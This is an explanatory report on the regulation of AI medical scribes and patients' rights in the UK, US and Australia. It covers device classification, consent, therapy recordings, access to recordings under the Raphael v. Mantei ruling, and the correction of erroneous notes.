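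### When a scribe counts as a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides how device law applies in Great Britain. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. On 29 July 2026 the agency explained in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) what this means for scribes. The table gives some of its examples.

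| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the visit for a clinician to review | No |
| Summarises the visit for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests billing or record codes for conditions named aloud | No |
| Summarises the visit, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers optional "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

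The two summarising products in the table differ only in the maker's claims about them. Those claims matter because the law defines a product's purpose by its labelling, instructions and advertising. A maker cannot escape the rules with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if its sales material implies the opposite.

A hallucination does not by itself make a scribe a medical device, because the maker did not intend it. A scribe meant only to summarise would probably not be a device even if it mistakenly added a diagnosis that the doctor never stated, like the peptic ulcer in the Augnito study. It probably would be one if its maker had designed it to supply such diagnoses. The MHRA expects makers to design their products to reduce known hazards such as hallucination, but it leaves the use of non-device scribes to the health service.

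### What Class I registration proves

Device law sorts products into classes by risk. A scribe that supplies a diagnosis, or decisive information for making one, would usually fall into Class IIa, and an outside body would have to certify it. Other scribes that count as devices fall into Class I, the lowest-risk class. Fortune (2025) compared Class I products to examination lights and bandages.

The maker of a Class I scribe judges for itself whether the product complies and, as the MHRA explains, writes a statement declaring that it does. No outside body has to assess a Class I device unless it is sterile or has a measuring function. The maker then registers the product and pays an annual fee, currently £300 for each category of device. The MHRA may ask for technical documents, but according to its *Register medical devices to place on the market*, registration does not represent "any form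 of accreditation, certification, approval or endorsement".

Class I registration does not show that anyone outside the company has measured how often a scribe makes mistakes, or guarantee that clinicians will catch them. Fortune reported that an AI tool in this class made factual errors about a patient, and that the practice apparently failed to deal with them before they entered the record.

If a scribe is a medical device, its maker must monitor how it performs after it goes on sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. These duties do not apply to a scribe that is not a device, but NHS England requires suppliers of any digital product used in the NHS to follow a clinical safety standard called DCB0129. Hospitals should ask to see the resulting safety report.

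### Are the 27 scribes in use regulated?

Some accounts say AI scribes in England must be registered as medical devices, while others say none is regulated as one. These accounts conflict mostly because the policy changed in July 2026.

NHS England published the first version of its adoption guidance in April 2025. That version treated a scribe as a medical device if clinicians used its summaries for a medical purpose, as Sinclair McAusland explained at the time in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*. NHS England later set up a national list of suppliers. Its notice inviting applications, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, said that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", although the regulator says that class 1 registration is not accreditation. Ontario's auditor cited England's requirement as a model in May 2026.

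The regulator's guidance in July removed the basis for requiring every scribe to register, although the underlying 2002 regulations had not changed. NHS England then revised its adoption guidance to ask for registration only "as applicable".

A month later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that 27 scribes were in use in England and that none was regulated as a medical device. The second claim is too broad, because suppliers that joined the list under the earlier rule had to hold Class I status, and some presumably still do. Any product that suggests diagnoses also remains a device. It would be more accurate to say that a scribe no longer has to be registered if it only transcribes and summarises.

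The figure of 27 is probably the number of suppliers on the national list at the time. The list had 19 in January 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026), and 30 by 8 October. The number of listed suppliers does not show how many products clinicians use. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes marketed to British clinicians in November 2025, before the list appeared. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could find only six of those on the regulator's register. Fortune reported that NHS England had warned GPs and hospitals about unapproved scribes in June 2025.

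A place on the list is weak evidence of quality because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks their supporting documents only for completeness. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* states that "all assurance and decision-making" is up to local NHS organisations. Ontario's test was small, but its evaluators did read notes that each product had written.

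### Objections to the July decision

The Royal College of Physicians argued that a scribe both transcribes and selects what is important enough to include in the summary. If it omits a symptom, the next doctor may make a different decision, whatever the maker's intended purpose. The college also objected that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them, and the regulator's own examples confirm this. It was also concerned that clinicians and hospitals would bear more of the responsibility for errors.

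Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ's *AI scribes* said the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. Physicians missed two-thirds of faulty drafts when errors were planted in them, which supports this concern.

The critics are right that the maker's stated purpose is a poor guide to how much harm an omission can do. But restoring Class I registration would mainly bring back monitoring and incident reporting. It would not require an independent test of the notes before a scribe went on sale. That would require the government to put scribes in a higher class or the NHS to set its own accuracy standard.

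### What Healthwatch England found

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, investigated AI scribes after patients complained that they were putting errors in their records. It published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* on 16 July 2026. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults for it in April 2026, and 44 people sent in their own stories.

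In the poll, 81% wanted health professionals to ask for explicit consent before using a scribe (Pickover, 2026, *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools*). Another 11% did not want to be asked every time but wanted to be able to opt out. On the government's plan to introduce scribes across the health service, 38% were in favour and 37% against, but more people were strongly opposed (21%) than strongly in favour (11%). Some 69% would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the notes.

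Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people polled who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Most of them probably had visits without one, since only 14% of general practitioners in the August 2025 survey used a scribe. The poll cannot show how many of the others were recorded without being told.

Patients' stories show that some are not told about the AI at their appointment. One patient found out "completely by chance" a few days after a visit that the practice was using it. Another said that the practice's website mentioned opting out but nobody brought it up at the appointment, and that they would have told the GP less if they had known. Patients can also misunderstand when a clinician does tell them. One man thought he was going to talk to another doctor, not that a device would take notes.

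Healthwatch England described one clear clinical error, a summary that gave a patient the wrong diagnosis. The patient, a healthcare professional, noticed the error and was told it was a typo. Another patient said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch concluded that it was unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. The 44 people chose to come forward, so their stories cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

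Press coverage on 31 August described the errors in drug names. Stanciuc, citing the Guardian's report of a Healthwatch warning, described a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. Another note included an instruction to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In another case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told that they had the damage.

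In the survey of general practitioners, 32% of scribe users said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Even so, 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones (*Ambient AI in primary care*).

### The response from NHS England and the regulator

NHS England and the MHRA set out their position in a joint letter to hospitals on 29 July, 13 days after Healthwatch published its findings. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) acknowledges that scribes' output may contain inaccuracies and repeats that users must review and approve it before relying on it for patient care, but it does not mention Healthwatch.

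The letter asks hospital boards to train staff, monitor risks and consider automation bias. It also recommends contracts that let a hospital audit the supplier and respond to changes in the product, including updates to the AI model. This is sensible, since an update could make an earlier accuracy test obsolete. But the letter sets no maximum error rate and does not say how many notes a hospital should audit. It also leaves the consent rule unchanged, although most people in the poll wanted clinicians to ask for consent.

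Healthwatch proposed changes that would not require a new law. Clinics would mention the scribe when patients book, and explain how long they keep the data and whom to contact about an error. Regulators would agree on how clinicians should check notes and where patients can take a complaint. Booking notices would help patients such as Mrs Hale, who otherwise has to decide about the recording while the doctor is waiting to start.

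### British Columbia and Australia

British Columbia's privacy commissioner gives consent a more prominent role. Guidance that OIPC (2026) announced on 28 January emphasises that patients can decline a scribe or withdraw their consent. It covers most primary care clinics and clinicians who run their own practices, but not public healthcare bodies, which follow a different privacy law. A patient's rights may therefore depend on where the visit is, whereas NHS England's rule is the same for GP practices and hospitals.

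In England, Dr Lind could tell Mrs Hale that she is using a scribe and start recording without asking for her consent. In Australia, she would ask first, because Ahpra, the agency that registers health professionals, advises clinicians to obtain informed consent before using a scribe and ideally to note the patient's answer in the record.

A confident patient can avoid being recorded in all three places by saying no. The difference between the three matters more for a patient who is reluctant to interrupt a doctor. In England, the scribe records that patient unless she speaks up, and Healthwatch warns that some patients will keep quiet about a sensitive problem rather than ask the doctor to switch the scribe off.

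## Mental health visits: sensitive recordings and the choice to refuse

Patients tell therapists things they may never have told anyone else, and AI scribes now record some of those conversations. In June 2026 The Markup published an investigation by Roxsy Lin, mostly about Kaiser Permanente. Kaiser, a large American health system, announced its rollout of Abridge's scribe in 2024. It requires therapists to get a patient's consent before they turn the scribe on. Several therapists told Lin that the request doesn't explain where the recording goes, how long anyone keeps it or who can listen, partly because Kaiser hadn't told the therapists.

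### What people at Kaiser reported

Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland who does not use the scribe, said that managers answered questions about privacy by saying that Kaiser complied with the law. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, said Kaiser refused her requests for an explanation.

Marcucci-Morris represents colleagues in workplace investigations, some of them over late notes. She said managers in these investigations frequently recommend Abridge as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. She said patients also often hear that the scribe reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, so they may feel guilty about declining.

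Pacheco had a similar experience as a patient. Her doctor told her the app would be on but did not ask for permission. When Pacheco refused, the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards, and Pacheco later changed doctors. The recording had presumably started without her permission, although California requires everyone's consent.

Kaiser told Lin that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent" and that it stores recordings for no longer than 14 days. Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* reports that a Kaiser spokesperson said the scribe was optional for clinicians and patients, but did not disclose how long Kaiser keeps recordings. It also reports that Abridge's privacy policy allows the company to de-identify conversations and use them to develop products. Kaiser says its patients' data is not used to train AI models,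 but patients elsewhere may not have that protection.

These accounts come from a handful of people, and Marcucci-Morris sits on her union's bargaining committee. Kaiser's mental health workers in Northern California held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026, and some fear that saving time will mean larger caseloads. The people who gave these accounts therefore have other reasons to oppose the scribe, though what they say about how Kaiser handles consent may still be accurate. Some of their colleagues like the scribe. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, called its drafts "pretty darn good" and uses the transcripts to finish her notes after a busy day. She would still prefer Kaiser to destroy each recording once her note is complete.

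### Why a therapy transcript is more sensitive

A therapist may write only a few sentences about a session, while a transcript can contain nearly an hour of the patient's exact words. Suppose Mrs Hale tells her therapist about a time when she considered suicide, cocaine she used in her thirties, and her brother's violence towards his wife. The therapist could note the suicide risk and leave out the brother, but the transcript would include what she said about him. His consent isn't needed, because recording laws require consent only from people in the conversation.

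Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told Lin that mental health information can be used against people in employment, child custody, immigration and security clearance decisions. Proof News had previously found that a telehealth platform was training an AI model on de-identified therapy sessions, and that one patient's transcripts had been exposed in court.

Clinicians sometimes leave sensitive details out of the record to protect patients. In *Off the Record*, an Australian report on scribes by Digital Rights Watch, one research participant described doing this intentionally "for the benefit of the patient". A clinician who uses a scribe has to notice such details in the draft and delete them. She also has to check that the draft includes any suicide risk, since 17 of the 20 products in Ontario's test left out key mental health details.

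### Psychotherapy notes and addiction records

HIPAA gives extra protection to "psychotherapy notes", but an ordinary AI-drafted note will usually fall outside that category. The category covers notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse what people said in a counselling session, and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record. A clinic generally needs the patient's written authorisation to disclose these notes, even to another clinician for treatment or to an insurer for payment.

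If Mrs Hale's therapist signs the scribe's draft and files it in the main electronic record, the note loses the extra protection because it is not kept separately. Moving it to a separate file would not protect all of it. The definition excludes prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress. Those summaries are much of what a scribe is supposed to produce.

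The transcript is closer to what HIPAA's rule on psychotherapy notes was meant to protect. A therapist could argue that a transcript stored separately counts as psychotherapy notes, but the definition dates from 2000 and does not mention software that records a whole session. If that argument succeeded, patients would have no right under HIPAA to see the transcript, because the right of access excludes psychotherapy notes.

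Separate federal rules, known as Part 2, cover records from federally assisted programmes that offer addiction treatment. Nobody may use these records against a patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. Changes in 2024 let patients give a single consent for their records to be used for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations. They also created a protected category for separately kept addiction counselling notes, modelled on the one for psychotherapy notes.

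Part 2 protection depends on where the patient speaks. If Mrs Hale mentioned her past cocaine use to a counsellor at an addiction clinic, Part 2 would normally cover the record. It normally would not cover the same disclosure to Dr Lind during the visit about her cough, because an ordinary primary care clinic does not present itself as an addiction treatment programme.

### State laws on recording therapy

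In August 2025, Illinois passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which requires written notice and written consent before a therapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent. Colorado followed in 2026 with *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services*, which also protects patients who refuse.

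| | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| Written notice | That the therapist will use AI, and for what purpose | The same, before the session |
| Written consent | Required, and the patient can withdraw it | The same, but one consent covers later sessions unless the use changes materially |
| Psychiatrists | Not covered, because the law excludes physicians | Probably covered |
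| Denying therapy after a refusal | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Penalty for the therapist | Up to $10,000 per violation | Professional discipline |

Illinois law requires consent to be "freely given", so a patient there could argue that consent given under threat of losing a therapist does not meet that standard. Colorado's explicit ban is much easier for patients to rely on.

Both laws apply to transcription as well as recording, so using a product that never stores audio still requires consent. The Sun Journal reports that a Maine mental health provider uses one such tool, Eleos, to transcribe conversations without recording or storing the data.

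Neither law requires therapists to tell patients how long the vendor keeps the data or who can listen, information Kaiser's therapists said they lacked. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) originally required therapists to explain how session data would be stored, used for training and deleted, but legislators amended the bill before the governor signed it on 13 April. The law requires written notice and consent for recorded or transcribed sessions, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick.

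Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also passed laws on AI and mental health in 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes them mainly as limits on software that acts as a therapist.

### The Australian report

*Off the Record*, which Digital Rights Watch published on 28 July 2026, warns about scribes in psychiatry and psychology but has no separate data on either profession. The group interviewed general practitioners, held workshops with patient and community organisations, and reviewed the privacy policies of 60 medical providers that appeared to use scribes. Thirteen of the providers had no policy on their websites, and only four of the policies explained the use of a scribe. The group found many of the providers on vendors' customer lists, so they may not be typical. Providers could also tell patients about a scribe in person without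 mentioning it in a policy.

One father told the group that a GP had used a scribe during his young son's appointment without asking. The note he later received included a statement that the GP had obtained consent, much like the entry Saucedo disputes in his lawsuit against Sharp.

The report also describes products marketed for mental health care. Lyrebird says it can generate mental health treatment plans, and Medow says its psychiatry product recognises when patients discuss suicidal thoughts or changes in mood, so that critical information is "never missed". The report cites no test of that claim. In Illinois, a therapist who used such a feature might have to show that it did not break the state's ban on letting AI "detect emotions or mental states".

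The report recommends that Australia follow Britain in treating a scribe as a medical device if it summarises visits. The day after the report appeared, the British regulator's guidance removed the basis for that treatment. This doesn't affect the report's proposals on consent, which include a right to refuse a scribe without losing care and a ban on drawing conclusions from a scribe's absence. Without such a ban, an insurer might assume that a patient who had the scribe switched off was discussing something stigmatised.

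### Patients turned away

At least two Australian practices have told patients to accept a scribe or go elsewhere. In 2025 Kobi Leins, an expert in AI governance, declined a scribe at her child's appointment with a specialist. She had reviewed the product's privacy and security in earlier work and did not want it to handle her child's data. Information Age's *Kobi refused a doctor's AI. She was told to go elsewhere* reports that the practice said the specialist could not do "timely assessments" without the scribe. The appointment was cancelled and Leins got her deposit back.

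The second case, from May 2026, involved a Melbourne psychiatrist whose registration form asked new patients to consent to a scribe. Patients who did not want one had to ask their regular doctor to refer them to somebody else. Digital Rights Watch also published a screenshot of a clinic's online form that would not accept a booking without consent. None of these three accounts involves a higher fee for patients who decline. Three examples are too few to show how common refusals of care are.

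A practice may have good reason to insist on using a scribe, since a specialist who writes long reports could see fewer patients without one. But in the five-centre American study, scribes saved an average of only two minutes per hour of scheduled patient time. Unless a specialist saves far more than that, the practice should be able to make an exception for the occasional patient who refuses.

Australia's regulators have not settled whether practices may turn away patients who refuse an AI scribe. Ahpra advises clinicians to obtain informed consent, but it did not tell Information Age whether they should take notes another way if a patient refuses. Outside emergencies, practitioners can generally decline to see a patient if they help arrange the patient's ongoing care. The privacy regulator says consent must be informed and voluntary, according to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right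 to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*.

Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group, argues that the psychiatrist's form was unlawful because patients had no real choice, but it reports no ruling on the form. A psychiatrist might be allowed to turn away patients who refuse to sign, yet the signatures of those who stay might not count as voluntary consent. Colorado's new law would probably prohibit requiring this consent for psychotherapy, but the Illinois law does not cover psychiatrists.

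As more practices adopt AI scribes, patients who don't want to be recorded will find it harder to go elsewhere. The share of Australian GPs using a scribe rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. Patients who need mental health care may already have few alternatives. California fined Kaiser $50 million in 2023 over long waits and other failings in its behavioural health services. A patient who has waited weeks for a therapist may not want to risk losing the appointment by refusing to be recorded.

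### How many patients refuse, and how many hold back

The best available figure on refusals is still the British GPs' estimate of no more than 10%, but the rate could be quite different in therapy. Saeed Akhlaghpour, a researcher at the University of Queensland, told Information Age that patients are more willing to consent when clinicians explain clearly what happens to the data than when the explanation is vague. This finding about willingness does not show what patients do when a doctor is waiting for an answer.

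Patients may withhold information even when few refuse to be recorded. Someone who feels unable to refuse may agree to the recording and then not mention drinking or abuse. Others may avoid the clinic altogether, and a count of refusals would miss both groups. According to Digital Rights Watch, NHS England advises services to monitor whether any groups of patients hesitate to seek care because they object to scribes.

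The evidence that recording makes people withhold information is mostly predictions and opinions. The patient who spoke to Healthwatch England said they would have shared less if they had known about the scribe. Marcucci-Morris believes that recording changes how patients behave in therapy, but she does not use the scribe herself. The summary of *Off the Record* states that there "is" a chilling effect on disclosure, but the full discussion says only that patients "may" censor themselves and that further research is needed.

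None of these sources compares what patients disclosed with and without a scribe. To test this, researchers could ask patients to fill in a confidential questionnaire about drug use, abuse and suicidal thoughts, then randomly assign visits to have a scribe or not. Afterwards, each patient could report privately which of those subjects they had raised and which they had kept back. Comparing notes would not be enough, because a scribe might write down more of what patients say even if they say less. Researchers also could not record the visits without a scribe, because recording is what they want to test.

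## Raphael v. Mantei: who may obtain the recording and correct the note

On 7 August 2026, a judge in Washington State ruled that a patient had no right to the recording an AI scribe had made of her telehealth visit. Patients there can still get the signed note and ask the clinic to correct it. But the recording may be the only way to prove that a note is wrong, and clinics often delete recordings within weeks.

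### The visit and the ruling

Gail Renee Raphael saw her primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State for the last time in March, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. They discussed the unsuccessful attempts to find a rheumatologist who would treat Raphael, and at the end of the visit the doctor withdrew as Raphael's doctor. Microsoft's DAX recorded the conversation.

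Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court for access to the recording through a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before deciding a case. She relied on the state's medical records law, Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 70.02 RCW* (2023), which gives patients a right to see and copy their recorded health care information within 15 working days of a written request. That information includes anything "recorded in any form or medium" that identifies the patient and directly relates to her care, so a recording of a medical visit seems to fit.

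The dispute was about an exception in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70.02.090*, which lets a clinic refuse access if it reasonably concludes that the information was compiled and "is used solely for" certain purposes, including litigation, quality assurance and "administrative purposes". Raphael argued that the recording fell outside the exception, and the clinic argued that it was purely administrative. AMA reports that the judge took "administrative purpose" to mean "for the internal operation or use of an institution". Helping a doctor write the record of a visit met that definition, so the clinic did not have to hand over the recording.

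A trial court's decision does not bind other judges, even in Washington. No appeal appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

An appeal court might focus more on the word "solely". If a doctor replays a recording to check which dose she prescribed, she is arguably using it to treat the patient. If a vendor uses recordings to improve its products, as the Dayton lawsuit alleges, that use is hard to describe as the clinic's internal operation. The legislature also wrote in the same law that patients need access to their information to correct mistakes in it, which a recording would help them do.

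The exception is optional, so clinics in Washington can still give patients their recordings if they choose to.

### Is a recording like dictation?

The American Medical Association and Washington's medical and hospital associations filed a brief supporting the clinic. They compared the recording to dictation and handwritten notes, which doctors have long used to prepare the record without treating them as part of it. They argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgement, and that recordings and transcripts "are merely temporary administrative tools".

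This comparison works well for the draft note, which resembles a typist's first version, but less well for the audio. A doctor dictates after the patient has left, so the tape contains only the doctor's account, while a scribe's recording also contains the patient's words. Suppose Dr Lind missed the wrong dose in Mrs Hale's draft and signed a note that says losartan 15 mg. A dictation tape could show whether a typist misheard Dr Lind, but a recording of the visit could show what she told Mrs Hale.

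The associations treat the lack of professional judgement in a recording as a reason to keep it out of the medical record, but that lack also makes the recording useful for checking a note. If Raphael and her doctor remember their last conversation differently, the recording is the only account that neither of them wrote, since the note is the doctor's version.

The associations' best argument may be that patients had no recordings before AI scribes, so withholding the recordings takes nothing away from them. A patient who wants a recording can also ask to record the visit herself or, in Washington, announce on the recording that she is making it. But few patients know before a visit that they will later need to prove what somebody said.

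### The case for deleting recordings early

A clinic that keeps every recording for a year ends up storing many intimate conversations, some of which include relatives who came to the appointment. Deleting recordings sooner reduces the risk that they will be stolen. Patients may also speak more freely if they know the audio will soon be deleted, although there is little evidence on this.

Patients often cannot judge the risk, because their clinicians do not know where the data goes either. Kaiser's therapists reported this problem, and *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* describes the same problem in Australia.

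Although these are good reasons to delete recordings, they do little to justify refusing a patient a copy of one that still exists. Giving Mrs Hale a copy of her own conversation would not expose it to strangers, though the clinic would have to consider that her daughter is also on the recording.

A single retention period will not suit everyone. Saucedo wanted his recording deleted sooner than the vendor's 30 days, while a patient who is slow to read her note would want it kept longer. One compromise would be to delete recordings after a fixed period by default, let patients ask for earlier deletion, and pause deletion whenever anyone disputes the note.

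### What HIPAA lets a patient obtain

HIPAA gives patients a right to see and copy the information in their "designated record set". Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the definition, which includes a provider's medical and billing records and any other records the provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. A clinic has 30 days to respond to a request and can extend this once by another 30, according to D3Rx's *HIPAA Right of Access Requests (45 CFR § 164.524)*.

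The signed note is clearly in the designated record set, but it is less certain whether the audio and transcript are. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) answered a similar question in 2002. It said that HIPAA does not require providers to record conversations or to keep recordings after transcription, but that any recordings they keep and use to make decisions about a patient may be part of the set. HHS gave the example of a health plan that tapes calls to its advice line, which does not have to give members access to the tapes if it keeps them only to review customer service.

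If nobody plays the audio of Mrs Hale's visit, the clinic can argue that the recording is like those tapes. The argument is weaker for a transcript that Dr Lind opens to check the dose before she renews a prescription. The clinic could reply that she used the transcript to write the note, then based her treatment decision on the note. HHS's answer, written two decades before AI scribes became common, does not settle this point.

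A clinic should not be able to refuse a request for the recording merely because the audio is on the vendor's servers. HIPAA Secure Now's *HHS offers guidance regarding HIPAA and individual access* explains that the right of access also covers information that a business associate holds for the clinic.

HIPAA has no general exception for administrative purposes. It does exclude psychotherapy notes and information compiled for legal proceedings, according to the text in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026). The legal-proceedings exclusion would not normally cover a recording made to produce a note just because a dispute followed. If the recording is part of the designated record set, Washington's exception would not help the clinic, because HIPAA overrides state laws that give patients less access. The passages of the Raphael order that AMA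 quotes deal only with state law.

A patient whose clinic refuses access can complain to HHS, which had published 54 enforcement actions over access to records by 2025.

### Correcting a note

HIPAA also lets patients ask a clinic to amend their records. The clinic has 60 days to act on the request and can take another 30 if it explains the delay in writing. It may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must include or summarise when it later discloses the disputed information.

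Washington's deadline is much shorter. A clinic there must normally respond to a correction request within ten days, or 21 if there is a delay. Kaiser Permanente's Washington correction form gives the same ten-day deadline.

A correction usually leaves the original words in place. Under Washington State's *RCW 70.02.110*, the clinic marks the disputed entry as corrected and adds the new information to the record. UW Medicine's *Request for Correction or Amendment of the Medical Record* states that the original information cannot be changed, but that a comment or clarifying note can be added. This can frustrate a patient who wants a false statement removed, but another clinician may already have acted on it, and the original wording would help explain why.

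Under the Washington law, patients have a right to correct only the information they have a right to see. If other courts follow the Raphael ruling, patients in those courts' jurisdictions will be unable to demand a correction to a transcript, even when a mistake in it caused the error in the note.

British and Australian patients have a stronger claim to the audio because data protection and privacy laws there cover personal information whether or not it belongs to the official medical record. The UK GDPR gives patients the right to obtain a copy of the recording and to have inaccurate data corrected. They can also ask the clinic to keep data it would otherwise delete if they need it for a legal claim. Australia's Privacy Act gives patients of private clinics similar rights of access and correction, while state laws generally cover public hospitals.

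| | HIPAA | Washington State | UK | Australia, private clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request for a copy | 30 days, plus 30 | 15 working days, or 21 if delayed | One month, plus two for complex requests | A reasonable period, usually up to 30 days |
| Right to the audio while it exists | Only if it is in the designated record set | No, according to the Raphael ruling | Yes, with some exceptions | Probably, with some exceptions |
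| Time to act on a correction request | 60 days, plus 30 | 10 days, or 21 if delayed | One month, plus two for complex requests | A reasonable period, usually up to 30 days |
| Who must hear about a correction | People the patient names, and others known to hold the information who may rely on it | Insurers that received the information | Recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Other organisations that received it and are covered by the Act, if the patient asks |

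The right to audio is worth little once the clinic has deleted it, which in England can happen within hours of the visit.

### The letter about psychedelic mushrooms

Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, says that a letter from her urologist falsely stated that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (Cockburn, 2026) reported the case for ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, on 13 August. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retold it from the ABC's report five days later, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

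Green had agreed to the scribe at her first appointment because she did not want to be "that annoying patient who takes up more of her time". After kidney stone surgery in March, she read the letter the urologist had sent to her GP. It suggested that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. Green told the ABC that she had never taken mushrooms.

The suggested cause may be the most dangerous part of the letter, because a GP who believes mushrooms explain the bleeding has less reason to look for another cause.

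The scribe may not have invented the claim. After Green complained, the urologist apologised and wrote that she could not determine how it had got into the letter. She thought it came from an error in the "dictation or transcription process". That could have been a mistake in ordinary dictation, or a misheard phrase that a drafting model turned into a medical explanation. The recording of the appointment might have settled the question, but neither article says whether it still existed. Whatever the cause, the urologist could have caught the mistake by reading the letter carefully before she sent it.

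The urologist corrected the letter, but by then the GP had the first version. An error in such a letter can spread. The GP's staff may add "drug use" to the patient's history, and the practice's software may copy that history into the next referral. Another specialist who reads the same claim in a letter from a different doctor may take it as confirmation. A scribe that draws on earlier entries could also repeat the false statement in the note for a visit where nobody mentioned drug use.

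Insurers can receive the entry too. Green was on workers' compensation and feared that a reference to illegal drugs could affect her case. The ABC had found that private health insurers were asking for patients' full clinical histories during audits. Cockburn does not report that any insurer saw Green's letter or that her payments changed.

Correcting the first record does not automatically correct the copies. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told Cockburn that patients struggle to find the source of an error and to get the record changed. Green could ask the urologist to notify the GP and any other organisation that received the letter. She would also need to check that the GP had removed the claim from any summary of her history, because replacing the letter would not change the summary.

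It is also hard to prove that the claim is false. If Mrs Hale's note has the wrong dose of losartan, the prescription and the pharmacy's records will show the right one. Green had no similar document to show that she had never said she took mushrooms. Her urologist accepted the complaint, but a less cooperative doctor could have insisted that the note was right.

### When the evidence disappears before the decision

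Suppose an American clinic's vendor deletes audio 30 days after each visit. Mrs Hale reads her note on day 20, sees a false statement that she uses illegal drugs, and asks the clinic that day to amend the note and give her a copy of the recording. Under HIPAA's deadlines, the following could happen:

| Day | Event | Does the audio exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scribe records the visit, and Dr Lind signs the note | Yes |
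| 20 | Mrs Hale reads the note and sends both requests | Yes |
| 30 | The vendor deletes the audio | No |
| 50 | Deadline to respond to the request for a copy | No |
| 80 | Deadline to act on the amendment request, or on the request for a copy if extended | No |
| 110 | Deadline to act on the amendment request if extended | No |

The clinic could meet every deadline and still decide after the best evidence was gone. It would then be comparing Dr Lind's and Mrs Hale's memories of a visit nearly three months earlier. A surviving transcript might help, but it might also contain the mistake that caused the dispute.

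HIPAA does not explicitly require a clinic to stop deletion when a patient asks for an amendment. Washington law offers more protection, since a clinic must keep a record of "existing health care information" while a request for access or correction is pending. Mrs Hale could argue that the law's broad definition of this information includes the audio. Under Raphael, a clinic may withhold a recording, but the ruling did not exclude recordings from that definition. However, the clinic could refuse her requests on day 21, which would probably end the requirement.

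The clinic could avoid most of this by listening to the recording as soon as Mrs Hale complains. It can do this before deciding whether she has a right to a copy. She should therefore ask the clinic in writing to preserve the audio and compare it with the note, as well as requesting an amendment.

None of this helps if she reads the note on day 35. Under Kaiser's 14-day limit, even day 20 would be too late. The Consumers Health Forum suggests patients ask whether they can get a copy of the notes and what to do if something is wrong. They could also ask when the recording will be deleted and read the note before then.

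### Who answers for an error in a signed note

The clinician who signs a note is likely to be the first person to answer for a mistake in it. McDonald (2026), in *Lost in ‘transcription’*, advises doctors on behalf of MDA National, an Australian company that insures them against negligence claims. She writes that notes from an AI scribe count as the clinician's own. Once they are in the patient's record, they are deemed to have been reviewed and approved, so a doctor who says she never read the draft is admitting a failure that doesn't excuse her. Government advice in the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) also makes clinicians responsible for using scribes safely and for the effects on patient care.

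To win a malpractice claim over an error in a note, the patient generally has to show that the clinician failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Suppose another doctor relies on Mrs Hale's note and continues her losartan at 15 mg, her blood pressure rises, and she has a stroke. Dr Lind signed the note with the wrong dose, but 15 mg is not a standard losartan tablet strength, so the second doctor and the pharmacist had a chance to notice the error. The court would have to decide how much each of the three contributed and whether the right dose would have prevented the stroke.

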